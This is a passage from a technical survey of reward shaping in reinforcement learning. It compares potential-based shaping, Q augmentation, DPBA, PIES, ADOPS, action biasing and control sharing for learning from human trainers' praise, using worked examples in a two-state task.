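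Klassen notes that the optimal state values V*(s) make an ideal potential. V*(s), the expected return from s under the best policy, is 9 in A and 10 in B. With these potentials, "forward" earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, "finish" earns 10 − 10 = 0, and "back" earns 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The agent learns the whole long-run loss from going back as soon as it does so. A designer who lacks V* can approximate it. Ng and his colleagues did this for a grid in which a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They roughly estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used minus that estimate as the potential.

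Knox and Stone tried to obtain a potential from a trainer by setting Φ(s) to the maximum of Ĥ(s,a) over all actions. If Ĥ were a true action value, this maximum would be V*, the ideal potential. But trainers tend to praise whatever is right in the current situation, and rarely give more praise in states nearer the goal. If a trainer correctly gives +1 for the best action in every state, the maximum of Ĥ is 1 everywhere, and the potential doesn't distinguish between states.

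The maximum records how much the trainer would praise the best action, but not which action that is. The equivalent agent starts with the same value for every action, so the competent trainer has taught it nothing about what to do. The potential used above for the careless trainer comes from the same formula, which is how praise for "forward" became a bonus for going back.

### Potentials for actions

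Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended potentials to pairs of states and actions, which suits feedback about actions much better. In their "look-ahead advice", the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The program therefore has to know the next action before it can compute the bonus for the last one.

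The sum along a path cancels as before, except for −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the agent's first action as well as its starting state. *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) explains that the learned values equal Q(s,a) − Φ(s,a). Because the amount subtracted differs between actions, the agent should choose the action with the highest learned value plus Φ(s,a).

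Skipping this correction does the most damage when the trainer is right. Suppose a trainer praises only "finish", with a weight of 3, so that Φ(B,finish) = 3. After learning, the value for "finish" is 10 − 3 = 7 and the value for "back" is still 8.1. A greedy agent using these values goes back, against the trainer's advice. Adding Φ restores the value for "finish" to 10, so the agent finishes. With the mistaken trainer, who praises "back", the uncorrected values would be 10 for "finish" and 5.1 for "back", and the agent would make the right choice anyway.

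Agents that adjust action probabilities directly, rather than choosing the action with the highest Q-value, need a different way to apply the correction. Xiao and colleagues prove that a potential that depends only on the state preserves the optimal policy for such agents, even when that policy is stochastic. They use a separate procedure for potentials that also depend on the action.

### Q augmentation

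In Q augmentation, the agent stores a table of values Q but uses Q + βĤ both to choose actions and to learn. Knox and Stone tested the method with Sarsa(λ), but Q-learning makes the algebra easier to follow. With learning rate α, the update after each step is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ max(Q(s′,b) + βĤ(s′,b)) − Q(s,a) − βĤ(s,a)].

Now write Z(s,a) for the sum Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a). If β and Ĥ are fixed, any change in Q changes Z by the same amount, so

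Z(s,a) ← Z(s,a) + α × [r + γ max Z(s′,b) − Z(s,a)].

This is the ordinary Q-learning update with the task's own reward. The trainer affects only where Z starts, which is βĤ if the stored table starts at zero. Z therefore converges to Q* under the usual conditions, however bad the trainer and however large the constant β. With the mistaken trainer and β = 3, Z(B,back) starts at 3 and ends at 8.1. The stored value ends at 5.1 because the agent has learned to subtract the trainer's bonus of 3.

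So although Ĥ enters the learning update, Q augmentation preserves the task's optimum when values are stored in a table, even if β never fades. The agent chooses actions by Z, and the trainer's influence on Z diminishes as the agent learns. The same substitution works for Sarsa, though its exploration must still fade.

Reducing β would do harm. Once an agent has learned from the trainer who praises "finish" with a weight of 3, its stored values at B are the same as in look-ahead advice: 7 for finishing and 8.1 for going back. If the designer then sets β to zero, the 3 is no longer added to the value of finishing, so the agent goes back. Knox and Stone were therefore right to hold β constant for Q augmentation while reducing it for their other methods.

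With β = 3, reward addition makes endless looping the best policy for all five trainers discussed earlier except the one who penalises "back". With Q augmentation, finishing is the best policy for all five, but the trainers still affect a purely greedy agent differently before it has learned anything.

| What the trainer does | Starting Z at B for "back" and "finish" | What a purely greedy agent does |
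|---|---|---|
| Praises "forward" | 0 and 0 | Chooses at random on its first visit and loops forever if it picks "back" |
| Praises "forward" and "finish" | 0 and 3 | Finishes at once |
| Praises "back" | 3 and 0 | Loops forever |
| Praises every action | 3 and 3 | Finishes on its first or second visit to B |
| Praises "forward" and gives −1 for "back" | −3 and 0 | Finishes at once |

The trainer who praises everything was the most dangerous under reward addition but is helpful here. The agent's initial values are all too high for an action that leads nowhere, so trying "back" once lowers its estimate slightly, and the agent tries "finish" next. Wiewiora describes this benefit of optimistic starting values, which a trainer's bias towards praise supplies automatically.

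Agents that get stuck recover through random exploration. With the mistaken trainer, ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the agent tries "finish" on about one visit in twenty, and one or two tries are usually enough. If β is 100, recovery takes roughly 200 laps, because each lap lowers the inflated values by only about 1 per cent. The size of β can greatly affect how long learning takes, though not its final result.

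### Three methods that agree only in a table

According to Knox and Stone, look-ahead advice and Q augmentation are equivalent when Ĥ is the potential, the sets of states and actions are finite, and adding the same constant to every action value in a state does not change the agent's choices. Greedy, ε-greedy and soft-max action selection all meet the last condition. The methods are equivalent because look-ahead advice adds γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) to the reward, while Q augmentation introduces the same two terms by adding Φ to the current and next action values, so the error in the update is the same.

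By the derivation above, starting an ordinary Q-table at βĤ is a third version of the method, and the simplest, because the program can discard Ĥ after the first step. Knox and Stone also tried this version, first training the agent's value function to approximate a multiple of Ĥ. Their later study, in 2012, covered four techniques, including Q augmentation but not this one.

The equality can fail when a compact formula replaces the table. In Knox and Stone's cart-pole experiments, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, Ĥ was a nearest-neighbour model that predicted ratings from similar examples, while the agent's own values came from a linear formula. A linear formula generally cannot reproduce a nearest-neighbour model exactly, so an agent that starts from the closest linear fit to βĤ does not have the same values as one that adds βĤ directly.

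A variation on the A–B task shows the consequences. Split B into two states, B1 and B2, with the same actions and rewards, and suppose that the agent's formula has to give them the same value for "back". The mistaken trainer praises "back" in B1 only, with β = 4. If the agent tries "back" equally often in both states, the outcomes are:

- **Starting from the trainer's values.** The closest fit to the trainer's 4 and 0 is 2 for both states. Learning then replaces it with the correct 8.1, and the trainer's mistake disappears.
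- **Q augmentation.** The program keeps adding 4 in B1 and 0 in B2. To correct this, the stored value would have to be 4 lower in B1 than in B2, which the formula does not allow. It settles halfway, and the total for "back" is 2 too high in B1 and 2 too low in B2. That makes about 10.1 in B1, enough to beat the 10 for finishing.

Q augmentation can preserve detail that the agent's own formula cannot represent, which helps when the trainer is right. If the trainer is wrong, some of the mistake may be permanent. Even when the formula can represent Ĥ, the versions still differ if the agent uses a neural network, because the effect of an update depends on the network's current weights, which are not the same in each version.

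### Harmless shifts that matter in practice

Adding the same number to the potential of every state, except those where an episode ends, does not change any preference between states and cannot change the best policy. Müller and Kudenko show that doing so can still determine whether an agent learns within a realistic time.

Suppose all Q-values start at the same number, Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action that doesn't end the episode, it moves that action's value towards R′ + γQ₀, where R′ is the shaped reward. The value rises only if R′ is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. A greedy agent will repeat the action if its value rises and try another if it falls. To guide the agent well, R′ should therefore be greater than (1 − γ)Q₀ for steps towards a higher potential and less than (1 − γ)Q₀ for all other steps.

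In a task with a reward of −1 per step, potentials between 0 and 1 and Q₀ = 0, the shaped reward of every ordinary step is below zero. The agent therefore lowers the Q-value of every action it tries, good or bad, and the guidance has little effect on its first choices. Müller and Kudenko correct this by lowering all potentials by b/(1 − γ), which raises the reward of every ordinary step by b. In this task, setting b = 1 cancels the −1, so the shaped reward of an ordinary step contains only the guidance.

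They tested this with Q-learning on a grid where the agent had to reach the opposite corner. The potential was based on the distance to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, the agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if b matched the starting Q-values. With other shifts, its performance did not improve at all in that time. Even with V* as the potential, an agent in a 25 × 25 grid failed to converge within 100,000 steps when its Q-values started at −1 or 1, though it converged quickly from 0.

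The shift has a drawback at the end of an episode, where the potential must be zero. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of −1 per step, b = 1 lowers the other potentials by 20, so any ending gives the agent an extra reward of 20. In the grid with that reward, runs with the correct shift either converged very quickly or failed to converge. The failures came from the limit of 250 steps per episode. Some agents had received the extra reward when the limit cut an episode short, and they kept returning to the place where it had happened. Setting the potential to zero at a cut-off preserves the optimal policy, as Grześ showed, but it can also draw an agent to the wrong place early in learning.

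In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network estimates the Q-values, the designer cannot simply choose the starting values. The untrained networks that Müller and Kudenko sampled mostly gave values between −1 and 1. Shifting the potential is easier than changing the network. In Mountain Car, with the car's speed as the potential, only shifts of b = 0 and b = 1 produced agents that solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, which gives a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, shifts of zero or below led to faster learning and better policies than no shaping. With any positive shift, the agents' scores stayed close to zero, probably because at γ = 0.99 a shift of b = 1 adds 100 to the reward when an episode ends, and early in training episodes end when the pole falls.

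None of these potentials came from a person. A trainer who rates every state generously also shifts the potential, but raising all potentials by 1 at γ = 0.99 lowers the reward for an ordinary step by only 0.01. To produce shifts as large as those in the experiments, the designer would have to multiply the trainer's ratings by a large weight.

Another problem is that shaping can penalize small improvements. When the potential is positive, a step that raises it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative bonus, because discounting takes away more than the step adds. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, any improvement smaller than about 0.005 lowers the agent's reward. To reduce this effect, Müller and Kudenko used potentials that grow exponentially.

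A potential based on a trainer's feedback may change during training as the trainer gives more feedback. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the best policies stay the same even then. However, shaping is no longer equivalent to setting the starting Q-values, because the potential changes after learning has begun. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, examines when such guarantees hold in deep learning systems, including those with replay buffers, which store past steps so that the agent can learn from them again. A buffer may contain bonuses computed from several versions of the potential, and a gain from one version may not cancel a loss from another.

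## Turning arbitrary advice into guidance that cannot change the optimum

Potential-based shaping is safe, but most people would find it hard to express their advice as a potential. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) describes an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state. She gives that state-action pair a potential of 1 and every other pair a potential of 0. With γ = 1, an agent that takes the action and then does anything else receives 0 − 1 = −1, so the shaping reward penalizes the action she meant to encourage. To avoid this, she would have to raise the potentials of whatever can follow the action, which requires knowing where it leads.

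The expert would find it easier to name the bonus she wants and let a program find potentials that produce it. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) sets three requirements for such a program. It should accept any advice, leave the best policy unchanged, and speed up learning when the advice is good.

### Potentials that change during learning

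A program that learns potentials from advice has to revise them while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this is safe if the program uses each state's potential as it stood when the agent arrived there. The bonus becomes

F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The agent then loses on leaving a state the same potential it gained on arriving, even if the program has changed that state's potential in between. The bonuses therefore cancel along any path, as they do with a fixed potential.

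Suppose an agent in the A–B task goes back to A when Φ(A) = 3 and Φ(B) = 0, which adds 2.7 to its reward. While it is in A, the program lowers Φ(A) to 1. Under Devlin and Kudenko's rule, going forward still subtracts 3, or 2.7 after one step of discounting, so the loop produces no net gain. If the program used the new potential instead, going forward would subtract only 1, or 0.9 after discounting, and the loop would produce a net gain of 1.8. A potential that kept fluctuating this way could make looping worthwhile.

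Devlin and Kudenko found that an agent can settle on a policy even if its potentials keep changing, contrary to what some researchers had believed. They tested this in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. In one version, each state the agent entered received a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential lay between 0 and the state's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. Neither potential settled, but over 100 repetitions the agents still learned the 41-step route. They took longer than an agent without shaping, as one would expect when the potentials give no useful guidance.

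Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that the original proof doesn't cover episodic tasks. According to Bahrpeyma, the result also holds for those tasks under the usual rule that the potential is zero at the end of each episode, while in tasks that never end the potentials must be bounded. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on the result to keep improving its potential throughout training.

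### Learning a potential from advice

Harutyunyan and her colleagues used changing potentials in a method called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA). Write R†(s,a) for the bonus the adviser would like to give. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second table of action values, Φ(s,a), for which the reward is −R†. After each step:

1. The program moves Φ(s,a) towards −R†(s,a) + γΦ(s′,a′), where a′ is the agent's next action. This is the Sarsa update with the advice negated.
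2. It computes the bonus F = γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a), using the value of Φ(s,a) from before the update.
3. It adds F to the task's reward and updates the agent's Q-values as usual.

Once Φ has converged, Φ(s,a) equals −R†(s,a) plus the discounted average of the next value of Φ. Rearranging this equation shows that the minus sign makes the average bonus equal R†(s,a), which is what the adviser asked for.

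In the A–B task, suppose the careless trainer praises "forward" with a weight of 3 and the agent's current policy is to finish when it reaches B. Then Φ(B,finish) = 0, Φ(A,forward) = −3 and Φ(B,back) = 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7. The agent receives a bonus of 0 − (−3) = 3 for going forward, −2.7 + 2.7 = 0 for going back, and 0 for finishing.

But the agent would receive these same rewards if the program added the praise to the task's reward. With shaping, going back is worth 10.8 and finishing is worth 10, so a greedy agent loops. DPBA has become equivalent to reward addition, even though its bonuses have the form of a potential difference throughout.

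### The missing correction

Because Φ depends on the action, the agent has to add it back when choosing an action, as in look-ahead advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues knew this, but in their proof they summed the bonuses from the start of learning, which leaves −Φ₀(s,a), the negative of the initial potential. Because they initialized Φ to zero, they concluded that the agent needed no correction.

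Behboudian and colleagues found that the initial potential is the right correction only for the first action the agent ever takes. For an action at a later time t, the sum of future bonuses starts at t and leaves −Φₜ(s,a), so the agent has to add the current potential, Φₜ(s,a). In the example above, this reduces the value of going back from 10.8 to its correct value of 8.1 and leaves the value of finishing at 10. Devlin and Kudenko's result has the current potential in the same place, but their potential depends only on the state, so it doesn't affect the choice between actions.

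The original experiments did not reveal the problem because they used only helpful advice. In a 20 × 20 grid, the adviser rewarded every move right or down, towards the goal. An agent that added this advice directly to its reward got worse over 100 episodes because it learned to collect the advice instead of reaching the goal. The DPBA agent learned faster than an unadvised one. If Φ had fully settled, the two advised agents should have received the same rewards on average, so DPBA's advantage probably came from the period before Φ settled.

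In cart-pole, the adviser rewarded the agent for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The table shows the average number of steps each agent balanced the pole in the last ten of 100 episodes, out of a maximum of 10,000.

| Use of the advice | With the best γ for each method | With γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Added to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Used directly as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
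| DPBA | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Advice can fail badly when a program treats it as a potential, as the 80 steps in the third row show. Reward addition did well because the aim in cart-pole is to keep going as long as possible, so an agent that keeps collecting praise is usually also doing the task.

Behboudian and colleagues tested DPBA with a bad adviser in a 2 × 2 grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the adviser gave it 1 for every move away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the DPBA agent did not converge to the best policy, and raising the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help. An agent that added the current Φ did learn the best policy.

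Unfortunately, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an unadvised one when the adviser was good. The substitution used earlier for Q augmentation shows why. Let Q′ be the value the agent learns from the shaped reward and Z = Q′ + Φ the value it uses to choose actions. Unless the agent immediately repeats the same action in the same state, one step of corrected DPBA changes Z as follows:

Z(s,a) ← Z(s,a) + α × [r + γZ(s′,a′) − Z(s,a)] + (the change in Φ(s,a)).

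Without the last term, this is ordinary Sarsa with the task's own reward. The advice affects Z only through changes in Φ. Praise lowers Φ, so good advice makes the recommended action look worse until Φ settles.

Suppose a trainer praises "finish" with a weight of 3, the learning rate is 0.1 for Q′ and 0.5 for Φ, and all values start at zero. The first time the agent finishes, Q′(B,finish) rises to 1 and Φ(B,finish) falls to −1.5, so Z is −0.5. Because "back" is still at zero, a greedy agent will go back next time. Without the advice, the agent would have valued finishing at 1 and chosen it again.

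### DPBA with human advisers

Behboudian and colleagues used only advice they had programmed themselves. *Shaping Mario with Human Advice* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2015) tested the original, uncorrected DPBA with people. Volunteers watched an agent play a version of *Super Mario Bros.* at 25 decisions per second and pressed a key whenever they thought it had done something good. They advised it for five episodes, and it then played another 95 alone. On average, they praised about 45 steps per run.

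During the five advised episodes, agents with advisers scored about 400 points, while unadvised agents scored −376. Overall scores, averaged over 21 runs each, were 774 with advisers who knew how the program described the game's states, 677 with advisers who did not, and 470 without advice. The difference between the two groups of advisers was not significant, which Harutyunyan and colleagues take as a sign that the method is robust to poor advice. However, people can recognise good play without knowing how the program represents the game, so this did not test bad advice.

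The short advice period may also have protected these agents from the flaw. They learned directly from the key presses, without a model that kept predicting praise. When the volunteers stopped, R† became zero, and Φ should have drifted back towards zero in the situations the agents kept visiting. The missing correction would then have shrunk to zero too. If a program combined DPBA with a permanent human-reward model, Ĥ would keep predicting praise and the flaw would remain.

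### Policy invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues replaced DPBA with a simpler method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). The agent learns Q from the task's reward alone. It also learns Φ from the negated advice, as in DPBA, but uses it only to choose actions. A greedy choice picks the action with the highest

Q(s,a) − ξΦ(s,a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, so the advice influences the agent for roughly C episodes. After that, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa learner and can find the best policy if it continues to explore.

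Since Φ is learned from negated advice, −Φ estimates how much praise will follow in the long run. This distinguishes PIES from action biasing, which adds only the rating predicted for the current action. It can help when praise comes several steps later, but it can also make the agent loop to collect praise again. In the A–B task, the careless trainer never praises "back", so action biasing would let an agent with accurate Q-values finish. With the same trainer and a weight of 3, PIES initially adds 2.7 to the value of going back, because praise for "forward" follows. The value of going back is then 10.8, as before, and the agent loops until ξ falls below about 0.70. This takes 2 episodes with C = 5 and 15 with C = 50.

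A designer would therefore want a small C for bad advice and a large one for good advice. In the 2 × 2 grid, Behboudian and colleagues tried values of 5, 10, 20 and 50 and used the best for each adviser, which was 5 for the bad one and 50 for the good one. They also tuned the learning rates separately. PIES reached the best policy in both cases, and good advice sped up learning slightly in a task that was already easy.

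The larger experiments used only good advisers. PIES learned faster than unadvised Sarsa in the 20 × 20 grid (C = 100, averaged over 50 runs) and in cart-pole (C = 200, averaged over 30 runs).

| Method | Value used to choose actions | Bad adviser in the 2 × 2 grid | Good adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPBA | Q′ | Did not converge to the best policy | Faster than unadvised Sarsa in the larger tasks |
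| Corrected DPBA | Q′ + Φ | Found the best policy | Slower in the 2 × 2 grid, with no speed-up in the larger tasks |
| PIES | Q − ξΦ | Found the best policy | Faster, though only slightly in the 2 × 2 grid |

The proof that PIES eventually finds the best policy holds for any C, so a poor choice affects only how long learning takes. But reaching the speed reported for each adviser required knowing in advance how good that adviser was, or running the experiment several times to find out. A designer with a new trainer usually can't do either. Bahrpeyma accordingly classes PIES as a method that recovers the task's best policy in the limit, and lists DPBA as having no formal guarantee.

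### Correcting the bonus for each action

Fading the advice to zero can also hurt an agent that still needs the help. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with bonuses from a curiosity program in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so rare that agents depend on a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. The paper's adaptation of PIES multiplied the bonus added to the reward by the fading weight, whereas the original uses the weight only in choosing actions. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the bonus neared zero halfway through training and never recovered.

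Some earlier methods instead cancelled the agent's bonuses with a penalty at the end of each episode. Because later rewards are discounted, a late penalty must be much larger than the bonus it cancels. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000 on the last step. Agents trained this way never scored a point in the game.

Forbes and colleagues keep the bonus but adjust it whenever it would change which actions look good. Their method, ADOPS, learns separate values for the task's reward (Vₜ and Qₜ) and the bonus (V_b). For each action it calculates

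L = Vₜ(s) − Qₜ(s,a) + V_b(s) − γV_b(s′).

L is the bonus at which the action would be exactly as good as the agent's current policy, counting both kinds of reward. If the task's reward alone makes the action worse than the current policy, ADOPS caps the bonus just below L. Otherwise, it raises any bonus below L to L.

With the careless trainer, a weight of 3 and an agent that finishes at B, L for going back is 10 − 8.1 + 0 − 2.7 = −0.8. ADOPS therefore penalizes the agent by slightly more than 0.8 for going back, which brings the value of going back to just under 10. The agent still receives all its praise for "forward", and finishing remains the best choice. ADOPS sets the bonus using what the agent has learned about the particular task, so this does not contradict the rule that only potential-based bonuses are safe in every task.

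An agent that is already looping is harder to correct. Its policy earns 14.2 in praise and nothing from the task, so ADOPS raises the bonus for finishing to 4.2. Finishing is then worth 14.2, the same as looping, so a greedy agent has no reason to switch. The proof therefore assumes that the learning algorithm never settles on a policy like this one, where changing a single action loses no value and gains value once the agent adopts the change. It also requires accurate value estimates, which an agent does not have early in training.

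For that reason, Forbes and colleagues also tried introducing the correction gradually. This version scored significantly higher than an agent with the uncorrected bonus, and every version of ADOPS scored higher than the adapted PIES. A human trainer's praise would be a different test because it is usually much sparser than a curiosity bonus, so the agent would have to learn its long-run value from fewer examples.

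### Potentials based on everything the agent has learned

Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on the agent's whole history, so it can reward progress in learning as well as towards a goal. For example, the potential might be the number of different states the agent has visited since training began. The agent may then receive a bonus the first time it reaches a state, but returning to that state doesn't raise the potential again.

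In ordinary reinforcement learning, they prove that such a potential eventually becomes harmless if it never falls and has an upper limit. The bonuses in an episode cancel except for the potential at the start and end, so the agent can still gain by raising the final potential. But under these conditions, the potential can rise by more than any given amount only a limited number of times. After the last such rise, the best policy for the shaped reward is as close as one likes to the best policy for the task. This guarantee is approximate and does not specify how soon it takes effect.

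In a Mountain Car test, an agent rewarded for its distance from the bottom of the valley learned to avoid the goal, since reaching it ended the episode and the extra reward. Using that distance as an ordinary potential preserved the best policy but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost its bonus each time it rolled back. Using the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, helped the agent learn to reach the goal sooner.

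Lidayan and colleagues wrote these potentials themselves and did not use human feedback, but a trainer could supply a suitable one. It could be the number of different state–action pairs the trainer has praised, which never falls and, in a finite task, cannot exceed the total number of pairs. Praising the same action in the same state again would not raise this number, so the program would lose any information in how often the trainer praised an action, but it would also be much less vulnerable to a trainer who praises "forward" on every lap.

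### Recomputing old bonuses

When advice changes the potential, the bonuses in a replay buffer go out of date. Bahrpeyma warns that a program that recomputes them must recompute both halves of each bonus.

Suppose the buffer contains a lap from B to A and back to B, recorded when Φ(A) = 3 and Φ(B) = 0. The bonuses were 2.7 for the step to A and −3 for the step to B, which cancel after discounting. The trainer's feedback then raises Φ(A) to 5. If the program updates only the potential of the state in which each step ends, the bonus for the step to A becomes 4.5 while the bonus for the step to B stays at −3. The lap's discounted bonuses now add up to 1.8, a total the agent could never have earned. If the program updates both potentials, the bonus for the step to B becomes −5, and the discounted bonuses again add up to zero.

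With both halves recomputed, the agent learns from ordinary potential-based shaping with the current potential, so the best policy under the shaped reward is always the best policy for the original task. However, the correct Q-values change each time the trainer's feedback changes the potential. A neural network trained to estimate them must keep adjusting, and the invariance theorems do not show that its estimates will become accurate.

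## Using human judgement only to choose actions

An agent has to recompute old bonuses only if the trainer's signal is part of what it learns from. PIES avoids the recomputation by using advice only to choose actions. Action biasing and control sharing, which Knox and Stone tested in 2010, do the same more simply, because they use the human-reward model Ĥ directly instead of learning a second table of values from it.

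In action biasing, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a). With Q-learning and ε-greedy exploration, one step in state s looks like this:

```
with probability ε:   a ← a random action
otherwise:            a ← the action with the highest Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a)
take action a; receive task reward r and next state s′
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]
if the episode has ended:   β ← 0.98 × β
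```

In control sharing, β sets the probability that the human-reward model picks the action:

```
with probability min(β,1):   a ← the action with the highest Ĥ(s,a)
otherwise:                   a ← the ε-greedy choice based on Q alone
take action a; receive task reward r and next state s′
Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′,b) − Q(s,a)]
if the episode has ended:   β ← 0.98 × β
```

The last three lines are identical. The value update uses the task's reward and the agent's own Q-values, not Ĥ or β. Knox and Stone compare both methods to demonstration because the human-reward model guides the agent's actions, while the agent learns from the results as if it had chosen them itself.

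In their 2012 paper, Knox and Stone argue that action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly, without changing the agent's values. Designers usually add a reward for the same purpose, but it can guide exploration only by first changing those values.

### The five trainers again

The table shows what happens at B in the A–B task with each of the five trainers discussed earlier. The middle column assumes that the agent already has accurate Q-values.

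| What the trainer does | Action biasing makes the agent go back when | Action with the highest Ĥ |
|---|---|---|
| Praises "forward" (the careless trainer) | never | tie |
| Praises "forward" and "finish" | never | "finish" |
| Praises "back" (the mistaken trainer) | β exceeds 1.9 | "back" |
| Praises every action | never | tie |
| Praises "forward" and gives −1 for "back" | never | "finish" |

The careless trainer never misleads an agent that uses action biasing, however large β is. At B the agent compares 10 + 0 with 8.1 + 0, so the praise it would receive at A doesn't affect its choice.

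The mistaken trainer raises the score of "back" to 8.1 + β, which is higher than the 10 for "finish" while β is above 1.9. If β starts at 5 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, this lasts for 48 episodes. During that time, an agent with ε = 0.1 picks "finish" on only one in twenty visits to B, so the 48 episodes take about 960 visits. In the 49th episode β is about 1.896, and the agent immediately starts to favor "finish". Its Q-values were correct throughout, so it has nothing to unlearn, unlike an agent that learned from added rewards.

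Control sharing handles the same trainers less well. The careless trainer has no opinion about B, so both ratings are zero, but the program still has to pick the action with the highest Ĥ. If it breaks ties at random, it sends the agent back on half the visits it controls. If it takes the first action on its list and that is "back", the careless trainer does as much damage as the mistaken one. The program can avoid this by leaving the choice to the agent whenever the ratings are tied. Even then, rating "back" 0.01 higher than "finish" has the same effect as rating it 1 higher, whereas action biasing takes the size of the difference into account.

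With the mistaken trainer and β = 1, control sharing picks "back" every time, so the first episode never ends. Since β falls only at the end of an episode, it stays at 1. A time limit ends the episode and lets β fall. If the agent itself always chooses "finish", the second episode takes an average of 50 visits to B and the third about 25. After 100 episodes, the human-reward model still makes about 13 per cent of the choices. Control sharing has no threshold like 1.9 below which a mistaken trainer becomes harmless, so bad advice keeps delaying the agent a little until β is practically zero.

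### Two older versions of the same idea

*Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2012) describes a class of algorithms that combine an agent's values with a heuristic function H when choosing actions. The earliest, heuristically accelerated Q-learning, dates from 2004. In its simplest form, it chooses the action with the highest Q(s,a) + ξH(s,a), where ξ is a weight. Knox and Stone point out that when the heuristic is Ĥ, this is action biasing.

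Bianchi and colleagues suggest a different size of bonus, just large enough to give the recommended action the highest total. If three actions have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the heuristic favours the first, that action gets a bonus of 0.21, which puts it 0.01 ahead. For the mistaken trainer, the bonus for "back" would be slightly more than 1.9, and it would grow if the agent learned that going back was worse than it had estimated. Advice in this form always overrides the agent's own estimates until the designer withdraws it, whereas with a fixed β the agent's experience can outweigh the advice.

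Bianchi and colleagues tested the approach in Mountain Car with a rule they wrote themselves, which pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. Over 30 training sessions of up to 500 episodes, the best solutions that Q-learning found took an average of 430 steps without the heuristic and 115 with it. For Sarsa(λ), the averages were 171 and 119. The heuristic helped most early in training, and the gap between the learning curves later narrowed. Because the rule is a good strategy for this task, the experiment shows how much good advice can help but does not test bad advice.

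Control sharing also has a predecessor in Fernández and Veloso's (2006) *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which lets an agent reuse a policy it has already learned for a different goal in the same environment. At each step, the agent follows the old policy with probability ψ and otherwise makes an ε-greedy choice from the values it is learning for the new goal. Knox and Stone call the two methods equivalent, which is true of the rule for a single step, but the methods reduce the guiding policy's influence differently over time. Fernández and Veloso started every episode with ψ = 1 and multiplied it by 0.95 after each step, so the old policy chose about 20 of the actions in a 100-step episode.

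If the mistaken trainer took the place of the old policy, this schedule would limit the damage within an episode. The agent would escape from B after about 4.4 visits on average, ignoring its own random actions. But it would still need that many visits in the thousandth episode, because ψ returns to 1 at the start of each episode. Under Knox and Stone's schedule, the early episodes are much worse, but the later ones are almost unaffected by the mistake.

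### Why the agent can learn from someone else's choices

The environment responds to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. For example, "finish" gives a reward of 10 whether it was chosen by the agent, by the trainer or at random. The trainer therefore affects which Q-values the agent updates and how often, but each update still uses a fair sample of the task's rewards and next states.

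Q-learning makes full use of this, since the values it learns don't depend on how the agent acts. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves a general version of this result. The paper studies tasks in which something, such as a safety constraint or a human supervisor, may replace the action that the agent's policy selects, as happens in control sharing. The equations that Q-learning solves have the same solution with or without the replacements, even if the replacements depend on the agent's policy.

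With a table of values, Q-learning converges even when human judgement influences the agent's actions, as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Bianchi and colleagues prove convergence under the same condition for their class of algorithms, in tasks without randomness. They note that ε-greedy choice meets the condition because its random actions ignore the heuristic. The trainer's influence must also fade for the agent to act on what it has learned.

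The two methods differ in how far the human-reward model's influence has to fade. Under action biasing with greedy choice, β only has to become too small to lift a worse action above a best one. In the A–B task, that means below 1.9. Under control sharing, the agent keeps making the trainer's mistakes at any fixed share above zero. If the share starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.98 after each episode, the shares add up to 50, so the human-reward model controls the equivalent of 50 full episodes over an unlimited run.

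The condition about continued trials can fail in a way that is easy to miss. Singh and colleagues show that the probabilities of choosing an action on successive visits to a state must add up to infinity. Suppose a designer fades exploration along with the trainer, starting at ε = 0.1 and multiplying ε by 0.98 after each episode. If the agent visits B once per episode, it will average at most five random choices there, however long it trains, and on average half of those will be "finish".

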